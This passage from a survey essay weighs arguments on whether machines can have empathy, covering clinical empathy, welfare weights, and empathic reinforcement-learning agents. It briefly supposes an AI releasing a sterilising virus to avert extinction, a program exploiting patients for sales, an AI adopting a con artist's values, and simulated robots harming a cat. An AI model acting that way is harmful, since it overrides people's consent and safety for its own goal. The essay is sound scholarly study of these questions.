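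Surprisingly, Coeckelbergh suggests building robots that learn to appear emotional and moral, and does not conclude that they need real emotions. He says human morality already relies on appearances because people can't observe each other's inner states. Coeckelbergh (2009) had already argued that performance is what counts morally. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about psychopaths, who are frightening partly because they are so good at appearances. The con artist who asked the widower about his wife also kept up a convincing appearance of concern until the money arrived.

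### Kennett's reply

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, uses autism to challenge the claim that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. If that were true, other people who lack empathy should be amoral too. Psychologists have often described autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many care a great deal about doing the right thing. Kennett concludes that a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral. She argues that they lack the "reverence for reason" that autistic people have, a concern to find out what one has reason to do and then to do it. She takes this to support Kant over Hume.

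One of Kennett's examples is Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who once met someone sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as reasoning driven by a concern to do right. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that Sinclair may just have wanted to do what people usually do, or may have been moved by the tears.

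Bollard's main objection is that Kennett doesn't distinguish cognitive from affective empathy. In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as other children did. In another experiment, autistic participants were worse at working out what people in photographs felt, but once the researchers told them, their emotional reactions matched everyone else's. Bollard concludes that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but largely keep affective empathy, while psychopaths have the opposite problem. Affective empathy might then explain the moral difference between the two groups after all.

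The evidence is less clear than that, since psychopaths also seem to have some trouble with cognitive empathy. Prinz cites research in which autistic people scored lower than others on six empathy scales but higher on personal distress, so an autistic child who reacts to a parent's cry may be upset without sharing the parent's pain. But the children also offered comfort, which counts against this reading, at least in that experiment.

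Kennett does not need a claim about autistic people in general, since one person with little empathy and a sound conscience would show that morality can exist without much empathy. But that person would still have other emotions. Autistic people feel fear, love and guilt, and a program feels none of these, so their example cannot show that a machine could be moral by reasoning alone. Hume might also object that "reverence" is itself a feeling. Kant called respect for the moral law a feeling, though one that reason produces.

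### Anger instead of empathy

Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but denies that those feelings come from empathy. Someone who hears about a robbery may share the victim's despair, but she feels anger towards the robber. Someone who sees a man give money to a beggar feels admiration, whereas the beggar feels gratitude. Blame also does not need a victim, since a person may feel contempt for whoever painted graffiti in the park while knowing that the neighbours love it.

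This gives Prinz another way to explain psychopaths. Children learn that hitting is wrong partly because punishment frightens, saddens or shames them, and partly because they copy adults' outrage. Psychopaths feel unusually little fear or sadness, so punishment teaches them less. Autistic children do feel these emotions, and can learn moral rules even if they share few of other people's feelings. It is hard to choose between this explanation and Bollard's, because psychopaths tend to lack both empathy and the emotions Prinz considers important.

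Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, reconstructs the general argument behind Prinz's theory, which is that moral judgements must be made of emotions because emotions are both necessary and sufficient for them. This conclusion needs a further assumption. A triangle, for example, has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but its sides are not made of angles. Alves (2013), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for making moral judgments?*, argues that the experiments Prinz relies on are insufficient evidence and may even support the opposite conclusion.

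Others accept Prinz's definitions but think he gives empathy too small a role. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) raises the objection that moral competence takes more than making moral judgements. For example, someone could judge every crime correctly and still be useless at comforting a bereaved friend.

Prinz does see a place for concern, which resembles Bloom's compassion. Empathy with a drug addict who has just taken a hit would mean sharing her euphoria, while concern means worrying about her. But on his theory a machine would also need something like anger, disgust and contempt to judge that anything was wrong. He mentions that disgust has moved people to campaign against gay marriage, and few patients would want it to influence how a hospital's software schedules their care.

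### Building emotion in

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) write in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that "all machines by default are psychopaths." They propose basing algorithms on how the brain handles decisions that affect other people, instead of on principles from Aristotle or Kant. They treat cognitive empathy as crucial, because a machine cannot judge an action without understanding how it will affect people's feelings. They suggest an empathy version of the Turing test, which would compare how well the machine and an ordinary person empathise.

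Gonier and colleagues argue for empathy by imagining an AI that calculates that population growth gives humanity a 60 per cent chance of extinction, and so releases a virus that sterilises half of all people. They expect most people to recoil because they would think of the effect on themselves, their loved ones and their society, probably in that order. Bloom objects to this kind of favouritism, so a builder who copies the brain still has to decide which of its tendencies to keep. Gonier and colleagues themselves describe experiments in which people obeyed orders to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks, and in which trainee priests on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan were less likely to help a stranger if they were running late.

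Michael Timothy Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama describe the mechanism more exactly in their 2022 specification of an empathetic AI. They start from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Their machine would likewise use one internal symbol for both cases. Each symbol has a sign, such as the word "burn", a thing the sign refers to, and an "interpretant", which links the two and determines how the symbol affects whoever perceives it. Suppose the machine's reward depends on interpretants, and it has learned that burning its own hand is bad. Seeing a person's burnt hand then triggers the same interpretant, which lowers the machine's reward again. The machine also has to tell its own experiences from other people's, or it would respond to the person's burn by cooling its own hand.

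This mechanism does not determine how strongly the machine should respond to other people's pain, or whose pain should come first. It also gives the machine a reason to look away from that pain, as the train passenger did by moving to another carriage. Bennett and Maruyama say the machine's goal could come from a learned concept of what most people in a population would consider ethical, but this leaves open which population to use. The choice matters because a machine that had learned its ethics in Huckleberry Finn's town would have turned in Jim, who had escaped slavery.

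Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, propose a much simpler "cognitive emotion", which adds weights to things such as human life. Their system would also alert a board of human overseers to conflicts. They do not say how large the weights should be or what counts as a conflict. Most moral decisions involve some conflict, so the board could end up seeing nearly all of them.

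*Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (DeBaets, 2014) lists four conditions for a robot to be a moral agent: a physical body, the ability to learn, "empathy in action" and an orientation towards the good. An engineer could check the first two fairly easily, but people are still trying to define the last.

### Keeping machines out

Other people conclude that machines without emotion should not make moral decisions at all. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took roughly this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing against giving computers tasks that demand wisdom. Nerantzi reports an emerging consensus that no current AI is a moral agent that could be responsible for the harm it causes, partly because it cannot be moved by people's interests.

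Even if this argument is right, machines could still make some important decisions. People let a smoke alarm decide when to wake them, although it is not a moral agent. The case against letting machines decide is stronger when a decision could wrong someone, as a criminal conviction could, because the person affected can reasonably demand that somebody answer for it.

Even a program that only gives advice can shape the decision, so advising is hard to separate from deciding. *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities?* (Tretter, 2024) considers programs that advise people and read their emotions. Such a program might notice that a military commander was unusually stressed and suggest that he pause or hand over to someone else. Tretter thinks too little emotion can harm decisions as well as too much, so the program should aim for a "balanced" level. He does not say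 what that level is, because it varies with the person and the situation, and suggests using averages for now. He also worries that people already find it hard to overrule a program that has analysed more data than they have. A commander who overruled this one might also have to persuade his superiors that he hadn't done so because he was upset.

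## The case that empathy must be felt

A program could detect that a military commander was stressed without feeling anything about it. Many writers would say such a program has no empathy, because feeling is part of empathy. On this view, a high empathy score shows only that a machine's replies seem empathetic to its raters. The worry is common in health care. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, counts 29 that discuss empathy or a lack of humanness.

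Kreitmair (2025) writes in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* that Linda, a Hippocratic AI chatbot, "expresses empathy as much as a refrigerator expresses remorse". In a company demonstration that Kreitmair describes, Linda phones a heart patient called Albert, played by an actor, and asks what he is excited about doing now that he is home. A text box appears with the words "Expresses empathy". Albert mentions his dog, and Linda asks about the breed. According to the company's unpublished survey, nurses and doctors thought Linda cared about patients more than human nurses do.

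### An argument from the clinic

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that better engineering will never solve this problem. They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy. Their argument, which they confine to medical care, runs roughly as follows:

1. A clinician who empathises lets her emotional response to a patient guide her attention, which helps her imagine what the illness is like for that particular patient.
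2. Attention of this kind requires emotions and a motive to help.
3. AI has neither. It can only represent a patient's situation and apply rules or inferences to it.
4. AI therefore cannot empathise, though it can imitate empathy.
5. The imitation deceives patients who think it is real, and calling it "empathy" lowers what people expect from human carers.
6. Empathic AI is therefore either impossible or unethical.

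Montemayor and colleagues support the first step with research on doctors and patients. A patient may say anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back", then wait to see whether the doctor responds to the anxiety before saying more. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations, but are more likely to follow those of a doctor they trust. They tend to trust doctors who seem genuinely worried when they hear something worrying.

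Montemayor and colleagues argue that a person who empathizes with a patient must be an emotional being who follows the patient's changes of mood because she wants to help. She needs no special inner sensation, they say, and attending to her own mental states can even get in the way. Their argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, because they think a conscious computer would still lack this motivation.

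So the argument relies heavily on its third premise. Montemayor and colleagues say that a program without an intention to help could help only by accident. But a chess program's good moves are not accidents, though it has no wish to win. A program trained on thousands of consultations might pick up patients' hints just as reliably. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that the same program would exploit those hints if someone had trained it to sell vitamins. That is a good reason to check what a program's training rewards, but it does not show that the program's help would be accidental.

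The medical evidence also supports the argument less than it seems to, because it links better results to what patients perceive. A patient who wrongly believes her doctor is worried may confide in him just as readily. If a machine could create the same impression, it might bring the same benefits, and the objection to it would have to be ethical. Montemayor and colleagues doubt that patients who knew they were talking to a machine would benefit as much, but say this needs research. They would allow a "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their emotions, as long as it isn't called empathy.

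### Three conditions for genuine empathy

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn treats feeling as essential to empathy in The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* (2024). She sets three conditions for genuine empathy. The first, congruence, requires the empathiser to feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion. The second, asymmetry, requires the empathiser to have the emotion only because the other person has it, and the emotion must suit that person's situation better than the empathiser's own. Two parents delighted by their child's progress share an emotion but do not meet this condition. The third, other-awareness, requires the empathiser to know, at least dimly, that the feeling is about someone else. A child who starts crying because another child is crying may lack this awareness.

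Misselhorn thinks that machines fail the congruence condition because they feel nothing, and that the question of whether they meet the other two therefore does not arise. Checking those two separately is still useful. Suppose a man tells a language model that his dog died this morning.

Whether the model meets the congruence condition depends on what counts as a feeling. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that messages about loss activate a pattern linked to sadness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that such patterns affect what the model writes. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. The model may partly meet the condition on a functional view of emotion, but it does not on Misselhorn's view.

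The model does better on asymmetry because it has not lost a dog, so any sadness-like state suits the man's situation better than its own. But the researchers found these patterns by having the model write stories about emotional characters, so the patterns can arise without a real person's feelings to respond to, as sadness does in people who cry over novels.

Other-awareness would require the model to keep the man's grief separate from the emotional tone of its own reply. According to Hybrid Horizons' *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, the Anthropic researchers found distinct representations for the current speaker and the other speaker. The model can therefore track whose emotion is whose, at least to some extent. Whether that amounts to awareness is again a question about consciousness.

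The case against the model depends mainly on congruence, and philosophers dispute whether empathy requires it. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, writes that most standard empirical accounts treat empathy as emotional at its core. But Persson and Savulescu's observer, who imagines his friend's sore thumb without feeling the pain, would also fail the congruence condition. Harrelson, in *Intention and empathy*, argues that theories requiring a matching emotion cannot account for important cases, including empathy with people outside one's own group.

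### What clinicians mean by empathy

Many health researchers would not require congruence either. In *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) trace a separate medical meaning of "empathy" to the 1950s and 1960s. In health care, the word usually means understanding a patient's feelings without sharing them, and communicating that understanding. Howcroft and colleagues reply to Misselhorn's article that it applies a stronger standard than health care does, and they think AI could plausibly meet the medical one.

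The medical definition makes empathy much easier to measure. A researcher can compare a program's description of a patient's feelings with the patient's own, then ask the patient whether they felt understood. Bloom's uncle liked doctors who stayed calm, so he might also have preferred this kind of empathy.

The con artist who phoned the widower would also meet this definition. The short definition leaves out concern, perhaps because its authors were thinking of human clinicians and took their concern for granted. Howcroft and colleagues also cite an analysis of existing medical definitions that lists further components, such as showing concern and acting to help the patient. A program can do both, so even this longer list does not settle whether a program has to care in order to be empathetic.

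Kreitmair goes further and argues that even cognitive empathy requires consciousness. She holds that understanding another person's perspective means imagining it, and that nobody can imagine unconsciously without first having done so consciously. This may well be true of people. But a program that correctly identified patients' fears, including ones they only hinted at, would do much of what clinicians want from cognitive empathy, whether or not it imagined anything.

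In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis asks people who say that AI provides empathy to specify which kind they mean, such as compassion. Specifying the kind would help developers, because different jobs call for different kinds. According to *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), a care assistant can be useful without making the patient feel truly cared for, but in therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, feeling cared for is linked to better health.

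### The cost of listening

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry argues that empathy matters to the person who receives it partly because it takes effort to give. Rubin and colleagues, who include Perry, explain that people have limited time and emotional energy, often avoid empathising, and save much of their empathy for those close to them. If a friend spends an evening listening to the widower talk about his wife, he learns that he matters to her. A chatbot would respond to anyone with the same enthusiasm and give up nothing to do it.

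This argument does not require the friend to share the widower's grief. She would still have given up her evening if she had listened calmly, or even with some boredom. Perry separately argues that people value the sense that someone is sharing their pain, and that they lose this sense when they learn a machine wrote the words.

Perry values the selectiveness that Bloom dislikes. People welcome a sign from a friend that they matter more than others, but the administrator of Sheri's waiting list should not give anyone that sign. Bloom sees some promise in machine empathy. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom and colleagues, points out that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people. The paper proposes that this simulated empathy could improve human welfare, though it acknowledges serious pitfalls.

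In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) reply that Perry is wrong to judge artificial empathy by today's systems. Developers design current chatbots to respond empathetically to everyone, but a future program could attach itself to one person, treat that person as more important than anyone else, and show more empathy as the relationship deepened. They expect its user would probably think its care was authentic.

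Tagesson and Stenseke also doubt that empathy has to be scarce to be valuable. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and were more likely to hug someone from another group. They think the people who were hugged would not consider the hugs less genuine if they knew what the huggers had learned. The experiment is weak evidence against Perry, because a hug takes the same effort whatever the hugger believes about empathy. The devoted program is a better reply, since it would at least be selective. But a company could run a million copies, each devoted to a different user, and no copy would have to neglect anyone else.

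Tagesson and Stenseke add that people's attitudes to AI can change. They cite another experiment in which participants found an AI more empathetic when researchers had led them to believe it had caring motives. This supports the pair's prediction that people may come to accept machine empathy, though the ratings again reflect what people believe about the author.

Tagesson and Stenseke accept that there may be obstacles in principle to full machine empathy, so their reply does not refute Montemayor and colleagues' argument. It is also unclear what a better machine would have to copy. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares the problem to building a theme park castle. Towers and parapets make the castle look right, but it might be more convincing if craftsmen had built it with 18th-century techniques. Similarly, authentic machine empathy might have to arise in something like the way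 human empathy does.

### What the recipient may lose

Misselhorn would say that a patient who knows she is talking to a program and feels better afterwards may still have lost something, because a suffering person has a moral claim to the attention of someone who can really understand. Anyone who leaves her with a machine assumes that it does not matter whether somebody is listening.

Kreitmair calls the missing element recognition, by which she means treating another person as someone whose reasons count. In her invented example, Mrs Miller wants to postpone a heart test because she has booked a flight to see her son and his new baby. Her doctor still advises against waiting, but takes the family's needs seriously as a reason. Kreitmair argues that recognition must be voluntary, conscious and mutual. The doctor could have ignored what Mrs Miller said about her son, whereas Linda did not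 choose to ask Albert about his dog.

How much this matters depends on what the patient wants and what else is available. Rubin and colleagues distinguish wanting practical tools from wanting human connection. A program may suit someone who wants exercises for managing stress. But the main reason people call crisis helplines is to have someone to talk to, and a program may not count as someone. Montemayor and colleagues also worry that managers at hospitals short of money may find it easier to cut the hours nurses spend with patients if they can call a program empathetic.

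### Feeling and measurement

People who argue that empathy must be felt often treat three separate claims as one: that machines feel nothing, that nobody can measure feeling from outside, and that good decisions require feeling. Only the second challenges the idea that empathy can be measured.

If machines feel nothing, their affective empathy can be scored as zero. But *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) points out that nobody knows for sure whether an AI could become conscious, or how we could be certain that it had. Someone who thinks feeling can't be detected from outside therefore can't be certain that machines have none.

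Psychologists face a version of this problem with people. They infer feelings from people's words, actions and bodily reactions, and they assume other people are built much like themselves. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one chatbot user said you can tell from a person's reaction whether their empathy is real or feigned, but not with AI. The widower was fooled, so this doesn't always work with people, but machines are harder still to judge. Nobody can currently measure felt empathy in a machine. A language model has no heartbeat to record, and because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, it could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any.

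The motive that Montemayor and colleagues emphasise may be easier to study. Researchers could test whether a program still helps a patient when helping conflicts with another goal, such as keeping her talking. This could show whether the program helps reliably, but it would not prove that the program cares about her.

Researchers also don't need to detect feelings to test whether good decisions require them. Schenk describes critics who think judgement depends on compassion and intuition, which no set of rules can capture. If they are right, machines without feelings should make worse decisions in cases their rules don't cover. Misselhorn herself says empathy might not be strictly necessary for morality, though she thinks it plays an important part.

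Researchers can measure how accurately a program reads people's emotions, how understood its users feel, and how much weight it gives to their welfare. Someone who thinks empathy must be felt can accept all three measurements and object only to the claim that they measure empathy.

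## Empathy as a weight on other people's welfare

The fourth position in this debate treats empathy as a number in a decision rule. In the simplest case, with one other person, the agent picks whichever option has the highest value of

U = (1 − *w*) × u(self) + *w* × u(other)

Here u(self) and u(other) are scores for how well an option turns out for the agent and for the other person, and *w* is the welfare weight. When *w* is 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both outcomes equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. This is the rule from the Dictator Game on a different scale, so a weight of 1 there becomes 0.5 here. If the value of money is again logarithmic, *w* equals the share a player gives away.

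Suppose option A gives the agent 10 units of welfare and the other person nothing, while option B gives them 6 each. If the agent puts weight *w* on the other person's welfare and 1 − *w* on its own, A is worth 10 × (1 − *w*) and B is worth 6 whatever *w* is. The agent switches from A to B when *w* rises past 0.40. An observer who sees it choose B learns only that *w* is at least 0.40. If the agent also prefers A to a third option that gives it 4 and the other person 6, *w* is at most 0.50. More choices would narrow the range.

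The rule separates caring from understanding. The con artist estimated the widower's welfare accurately but gave it a weight of zero. A devoted friend might give it a high weight but misjudge it, and buy him a puppy he doesn't want. So *w* is close to empathic concern, while cognitive empathy goes into estimating u(other). Neither affective empathy nor a warm manner appears in the rule. Developers who reward a language model for empathetic replies may therefore leave its *w* unchanged.

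### Edgeworth's fraction

The idea is at least as old as *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), by the economist Francis Edgeworth. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had distinguished egoists, who pursue their own happiness, from utilitarians, who count everyone's equally. Edgeworth thought there were many positions in between, where another person's happiness "counts for a fraction".

Edgeworth gave this fraction a symbol, λ, in a footnote about bargaining, and called it the "coefficient of effective sympathy". A purely selfish trader maximises his own utility, P. A trader who sympathises with his partner maximises P + λΠ in his calmer moments, where Π is the partner's utility. In terms of the rule above, λ is *w* divided by 1 − *w*. Two selfish traders could settle on many different bargains, some very lopsided. As their sympathy grows, each stops wanting the bargains that are worst for the other,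 and the range of possible bargains narrows towards the one with the greatest total happiness. Edgeworth thought this already happened in families and might one day happen in politics.

The sum makes sense only if P and Π are in the same units. Suppose someone halves all of the other person's welfare scores. Option B now gives the agent 6 and the other person 3, and the agent switches to it at a weight of about 0.57 instead of 0.40. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would have chosen B before and now chooses A, although nothing has changed for either person. The weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone settles how one person's units compare with another's. Moving the zero point, for example by adding 100 to the other person's score under both options, would not affect the choice.

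Edgeworth took it as an axiom that all pleasures are comparable. He suggested measuring them in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and counting each unit equally for everyone. He defended this as a practical principle and did not claim to have proved it.

He believed that observers could already tell roughly who had a greater capacity for happiness, and that people who enjoyed "higher" pleasures probably had more of that capacity. His approach therefore led to the uncomfortable conclusion that achieving the greatest total happiness would require giving those people a larger share of wealth. A designer who adopts a scale of welfare may also be adopting conclusions like this.

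### Harsanyi's observer

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, himself had doubts about adding together different people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist Ken Binmore (2009) quotes his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

The usual modern method of scoring utility relies on gambles, and it does not remove the doubt. Suppose Eve likes a guaranteed walk exactly as much as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a concert and a 40 per cent chance of staying at home. If home scores 0 and the concert scores 1, the walk scores 0.6. But home could equally score 0, the concert 100 and the walk 60, because both scales fit her choices. We therefore can't tell from her choices alone how her units compare with Adam's.

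The economist John Harsanyi (1955) described the welfare of a society as a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He imagined a sympathetic observer who judges an action by the "attitudes, wants, desires, preferences" of the people it affects (quoted in Heath, 1988). This observer chooses between two societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society they chose.

An observer with an equal chance of being either of two people gives each person's welfare a weight of 0.5. In the example, option A then averages 5 and option B averages 6, so the observer picks B. On the rescored version, B averages 4.5 and the observer picks A, so the choice still depends on the units used to measure welfare, which impartiality does not determine.

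Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people compare the utility of different people all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, for example, tries to work out which friend would enjoy it most. He can't just ask how much he would enjoy it himself, because people differ in their tastes, genes, education and experience. Harsanyi therefore proposes a single function, V(position, personal characteristics), which gives the utility that a person with those characteristics would get in that position. To compare utilities, an observer has to imagine being in another person's position with that person's tastes.

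Nobody knows the true form of V, so Harsanyi expects people to make mistakes in these comparisons, especially about those from other cultures. He insists that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. But he admits that he can't resolve some cases. When people claim to get great joy from an obscure form of abstract art that doesn't move him, for example, he can't tell whether they really enjoy it that much or are deceiving themselves.

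Harsanyi's answer works if, as he assumes, psychological laws determine how large Eve's joy is compared with Adam's. Others doubt that imagining oneself in other people's positions can reveal this. In *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Gandjour (2024) argues that neither Harsanyi's model nor several recent ones can compare how strongly different people prefer things. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) also finds flaws in Harsanyi's model but tries to repair it.

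### Where the exchange rate comes from

In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), Binmore discusses "empathetic preferences", such as preferring to be Adam in one situation over being Eve in another. Harsanyi had shown that, under mild conditions, such preferences reduce to a rate at which Adam's units of welfare trade against Eve's. Binmore expects culture to determine that rate.

Binmore thinks evolution first supplied these rates within families. Full cousins have a one in eight chance of sharing a newly mutated gene, so it makes evolutionary sense for a person to count a cousin's reproductive success as worth an eighth of their own. Outside the family, he thinks people pick up their rates by unconsciously imitating those they admire, so the rates should vary between societies and between situations in the same society. If he is right, a machine that learns its rates from people will learn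 local custom, whether good or bad.

Even with an agreed rate, who gets what depends on which rule people choose. Suppose Adam and Eve are dividing 12 units. Binmore attaches a number to each person, which he calls an index, and Eve's is twice Adam's. Under the egalitarian rule he describes, gains are proportional to the indices, so Eve gets 8 and Adam gets 4. His utilitarian rule maximizes the total after dividing each person's gain by their index, so Adam gets all 12.

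Engineers run into the same problem. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes two vehicles approaching a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. The vehicles' utilities are not comparable, so the designers give them a shared scale, on which passing without delay scores 1 and every 10 units of waiting time lowers the score by 0.1. The slow vehicle needs 20 units to get through and the fast one needs 10. If the slow one goes first, it scores 1 and the fast one scores 0.8. If the fast one goes first, it scores 1 and the slow one scores 0.9, so the slow one should wait. This scale treats a minute's delay as equally bad for everyone, which would be a mistake if the slow vehicle were carrying a woman in labour.

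### A robot that imagines being the cat

Researchers have also built the weight into machines that learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually learns how much future reward to expect from each action. Normally it then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave a simulated robot a second set of estimates that also took another agent into account. At each step, the robot does the following:

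1. It picks the action with the highest value according to its empathic estimates.
2. It observes its reward and the situation it is now in.
3. It updates its ordinary, self-centred estimates.
4. It constructs an imaginary situation in which it and the other agent have swapped places.
5. It uses its ordinary estimates to judge how good that situation would be for itself.
6. It combines the two values as β × own value + (1 − β) × imagined value.
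7. It updates its empathic estimates towards the result.

Bussmann and colleagues call β "selfishness", and it corresponds to 1 − *w*. With β at 1, the robot learns in the ordinary way.

In the first test, the robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a point for every step it kept working, up to 500. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The run ended if the robot was harmed, but a harmed cat was only removed from the grid. The robot's rewards included no penalty for hurting the cat. But it learned that collisions were bad for itself, so when it evaluated the cat's position as if it were its own, it gave a low value to situations where the cat was about to be hit.

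Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time at first, because the selfish robots had made themselves safer by getting rid of the cat. Eventually the less selfish robots learned to survive without hurting it. An ordinary robot with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also did less harm, so empathy was not necessary to reduce harm in this test. But with imagining the swap, designers don't need to list every possible harm in advance.

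In the second test, the robot and a simulated human could collect nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. Collecting all nine would earn one of them 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would earn them 7.4 in total. The fully selfish robot hoarded batteries. The shares were most equal with β at 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human.

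These worlds were very simple. Bussmann and colleagues also helped the robot by programming the swap by hand and letting it simulate the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

### Agents that never see each other's rewards

The cat and the simulated human behaved at random and learned nothing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) studied groups in which every agent was learning. Earlier researchers had made such agents cooperate by letting each one see the others' rewards, which is impossible between people and unlikely between rival companies' vehicles. In the new study, agents could see what the others observed and did, but not their rewards.

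Each agent first learns a model, *f*, that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same model to another agent:

estimated reward of the other = *f*(what the other observed, what it did, what it observed next)

The agent keeps a running total of these estimates for each of the others, with older rewards counting for less. In the more direct of two methods, it then learns to maximise

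own reward + *F*(running totals)

Here *F* is a social preference. In its simplest form, *F* is α times the average of the others' totals, where α plays the same role as Edgeworth's λ. Another form, inequity aversion, subtracts points when the agent is ahead of or behind the others. Mohamed and colleagues' second method leaves the agent's rewards unchanged and uses the estimates to adjust which actions the agent learns to repeat.

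In one game, five agents had to get out of a locked room. The door opened if at least three of them pulled a lever at once. Each agent that pulled lost a point, and each agent waiting at the door gained 10 when it opened. Ordinary learners earned nothing, because pulling the lever only helped someone else. The best of the agents that used their own experience to judge the others' rewards reached the highest possible total, 17.

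In a second game, apples grew only if some of the five agents cleaned a river, which earned them nothing. The agents in the most productive group could see one another's true rewards and simply valued the others' gains. They gathered 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. A group whose agents estimated one another's rewards and disliked inequality gathered about 12 per cent fewer apples, but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. A high weight on other people's welfare therefore does not guarantee fair treatment, because an agent that only adds up welfare ignores how it is distributed.

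The estimates worked less well in a third game, where agents had to leave some apples uneaten so that more would grow. The best group that used them gathered twice as many apples as ordinary learners, but groups that saw the true rewards gathered even more. Nearly all the extra apples went to a single agent.

In the locked room, the same three agents gave up earnings to pull the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of past earnings, which made further gains worth less to any agent that had been ahead. This spread the loss across the group, but earnings fell by about a quarter. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so often too many or too few of them pulled the lever.

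When the agents in the river game could see only the area around them, one group that disliked inequality gathered nothing, even though its estimates of others' rewards had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The agents also relied on a separate forecast of how well each agent would do next. With such a limited view, this forecast became unreliable, and the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

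### When others want different things

In the main experiments every agent valued the same things, so an agent could safely judge the others by its own experience. Mohamed and colleagues also ran the river game with two of the five agents valuing each apple at 2 points instead of 1. Agents that judged by their own experience could not detect this difference, but the poorest agent still did better in groups of such agents than in groups that saw the true rewards.

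The agents that could see the difference did not act on it either, and in every group the two apple-lovers ate about as many apples as everyone else. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm comes from assuming that others share one's tastes. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't handle agents whose rewards come from entirely different events.

People and machines often differ in that way. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat. They based their robot on the golden rule, which is to treat others as you want to be treated. They suggest that the robot may often need the "platinum rule", which is to treat others as *they* want to be treated. Harsanyi's V follows the platinum rule because it includes each person's characteristics, but a robot would have to learn what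 those are.

In an earlier paper, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) went further and proposed that an AI should work out other agents' values and adopt them as its own. For simplicity, they began by assuming that those agents had perfect values. If the AI instead learned from a con artist who targets widowers, it might adopt his values and help him find more victims.

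### Whose welfare counts

The formula also doesn't specify who the "other" is. The robot avoided hurting the cat because its programmers had told it to imagine swapping places with the cat. If there had also been mice on the grid, the robot would have ignored them at any level of selfishness.

When there are many others, a designer has to choose how to combine their welfare. Mohamed and colleagues' simplest preference uses an average. If an agent with a weight of 0.4 averages over 40 people, each person gets a weight of 0.01. Making everyone one unit better off then counts the same whether there are two people or two million. Bloom complains that empathy is insensitive to numbers, and averaging would build a similar insensitivity into the machine.

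Adding up everyone's welfare avoids this, but in a large enough group the agent's own interests would count for almost nothing. Bussmann and colleagues mention the alternative of considering only whoever is worst off. These are different moral views, and whoever sets *w* still has to choose between them.

### A judge with no stake

Many of the decisions that people want to automate do not affect the machine's own welfare at all. A program that manages Sheri's waiting list gains nothing from treating one child before another, so u(self) is the same for every option. Any *w* above zero then produces the same list. What matters is how the program weighs the children against each other:

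*a* × u(Sheri) + *b* × u(the other child)

Doubling both *a* and *b* turns up the program's empathy for everyone but doesn't change its choice, because only the ratio between them matters. Moving the ratio away from 1 means favouring one child, as many of Batson's participants favoured Sheri. A designer who thinks the children matter equally can set the ratio to 1, but still has to express their welfare in the same units.

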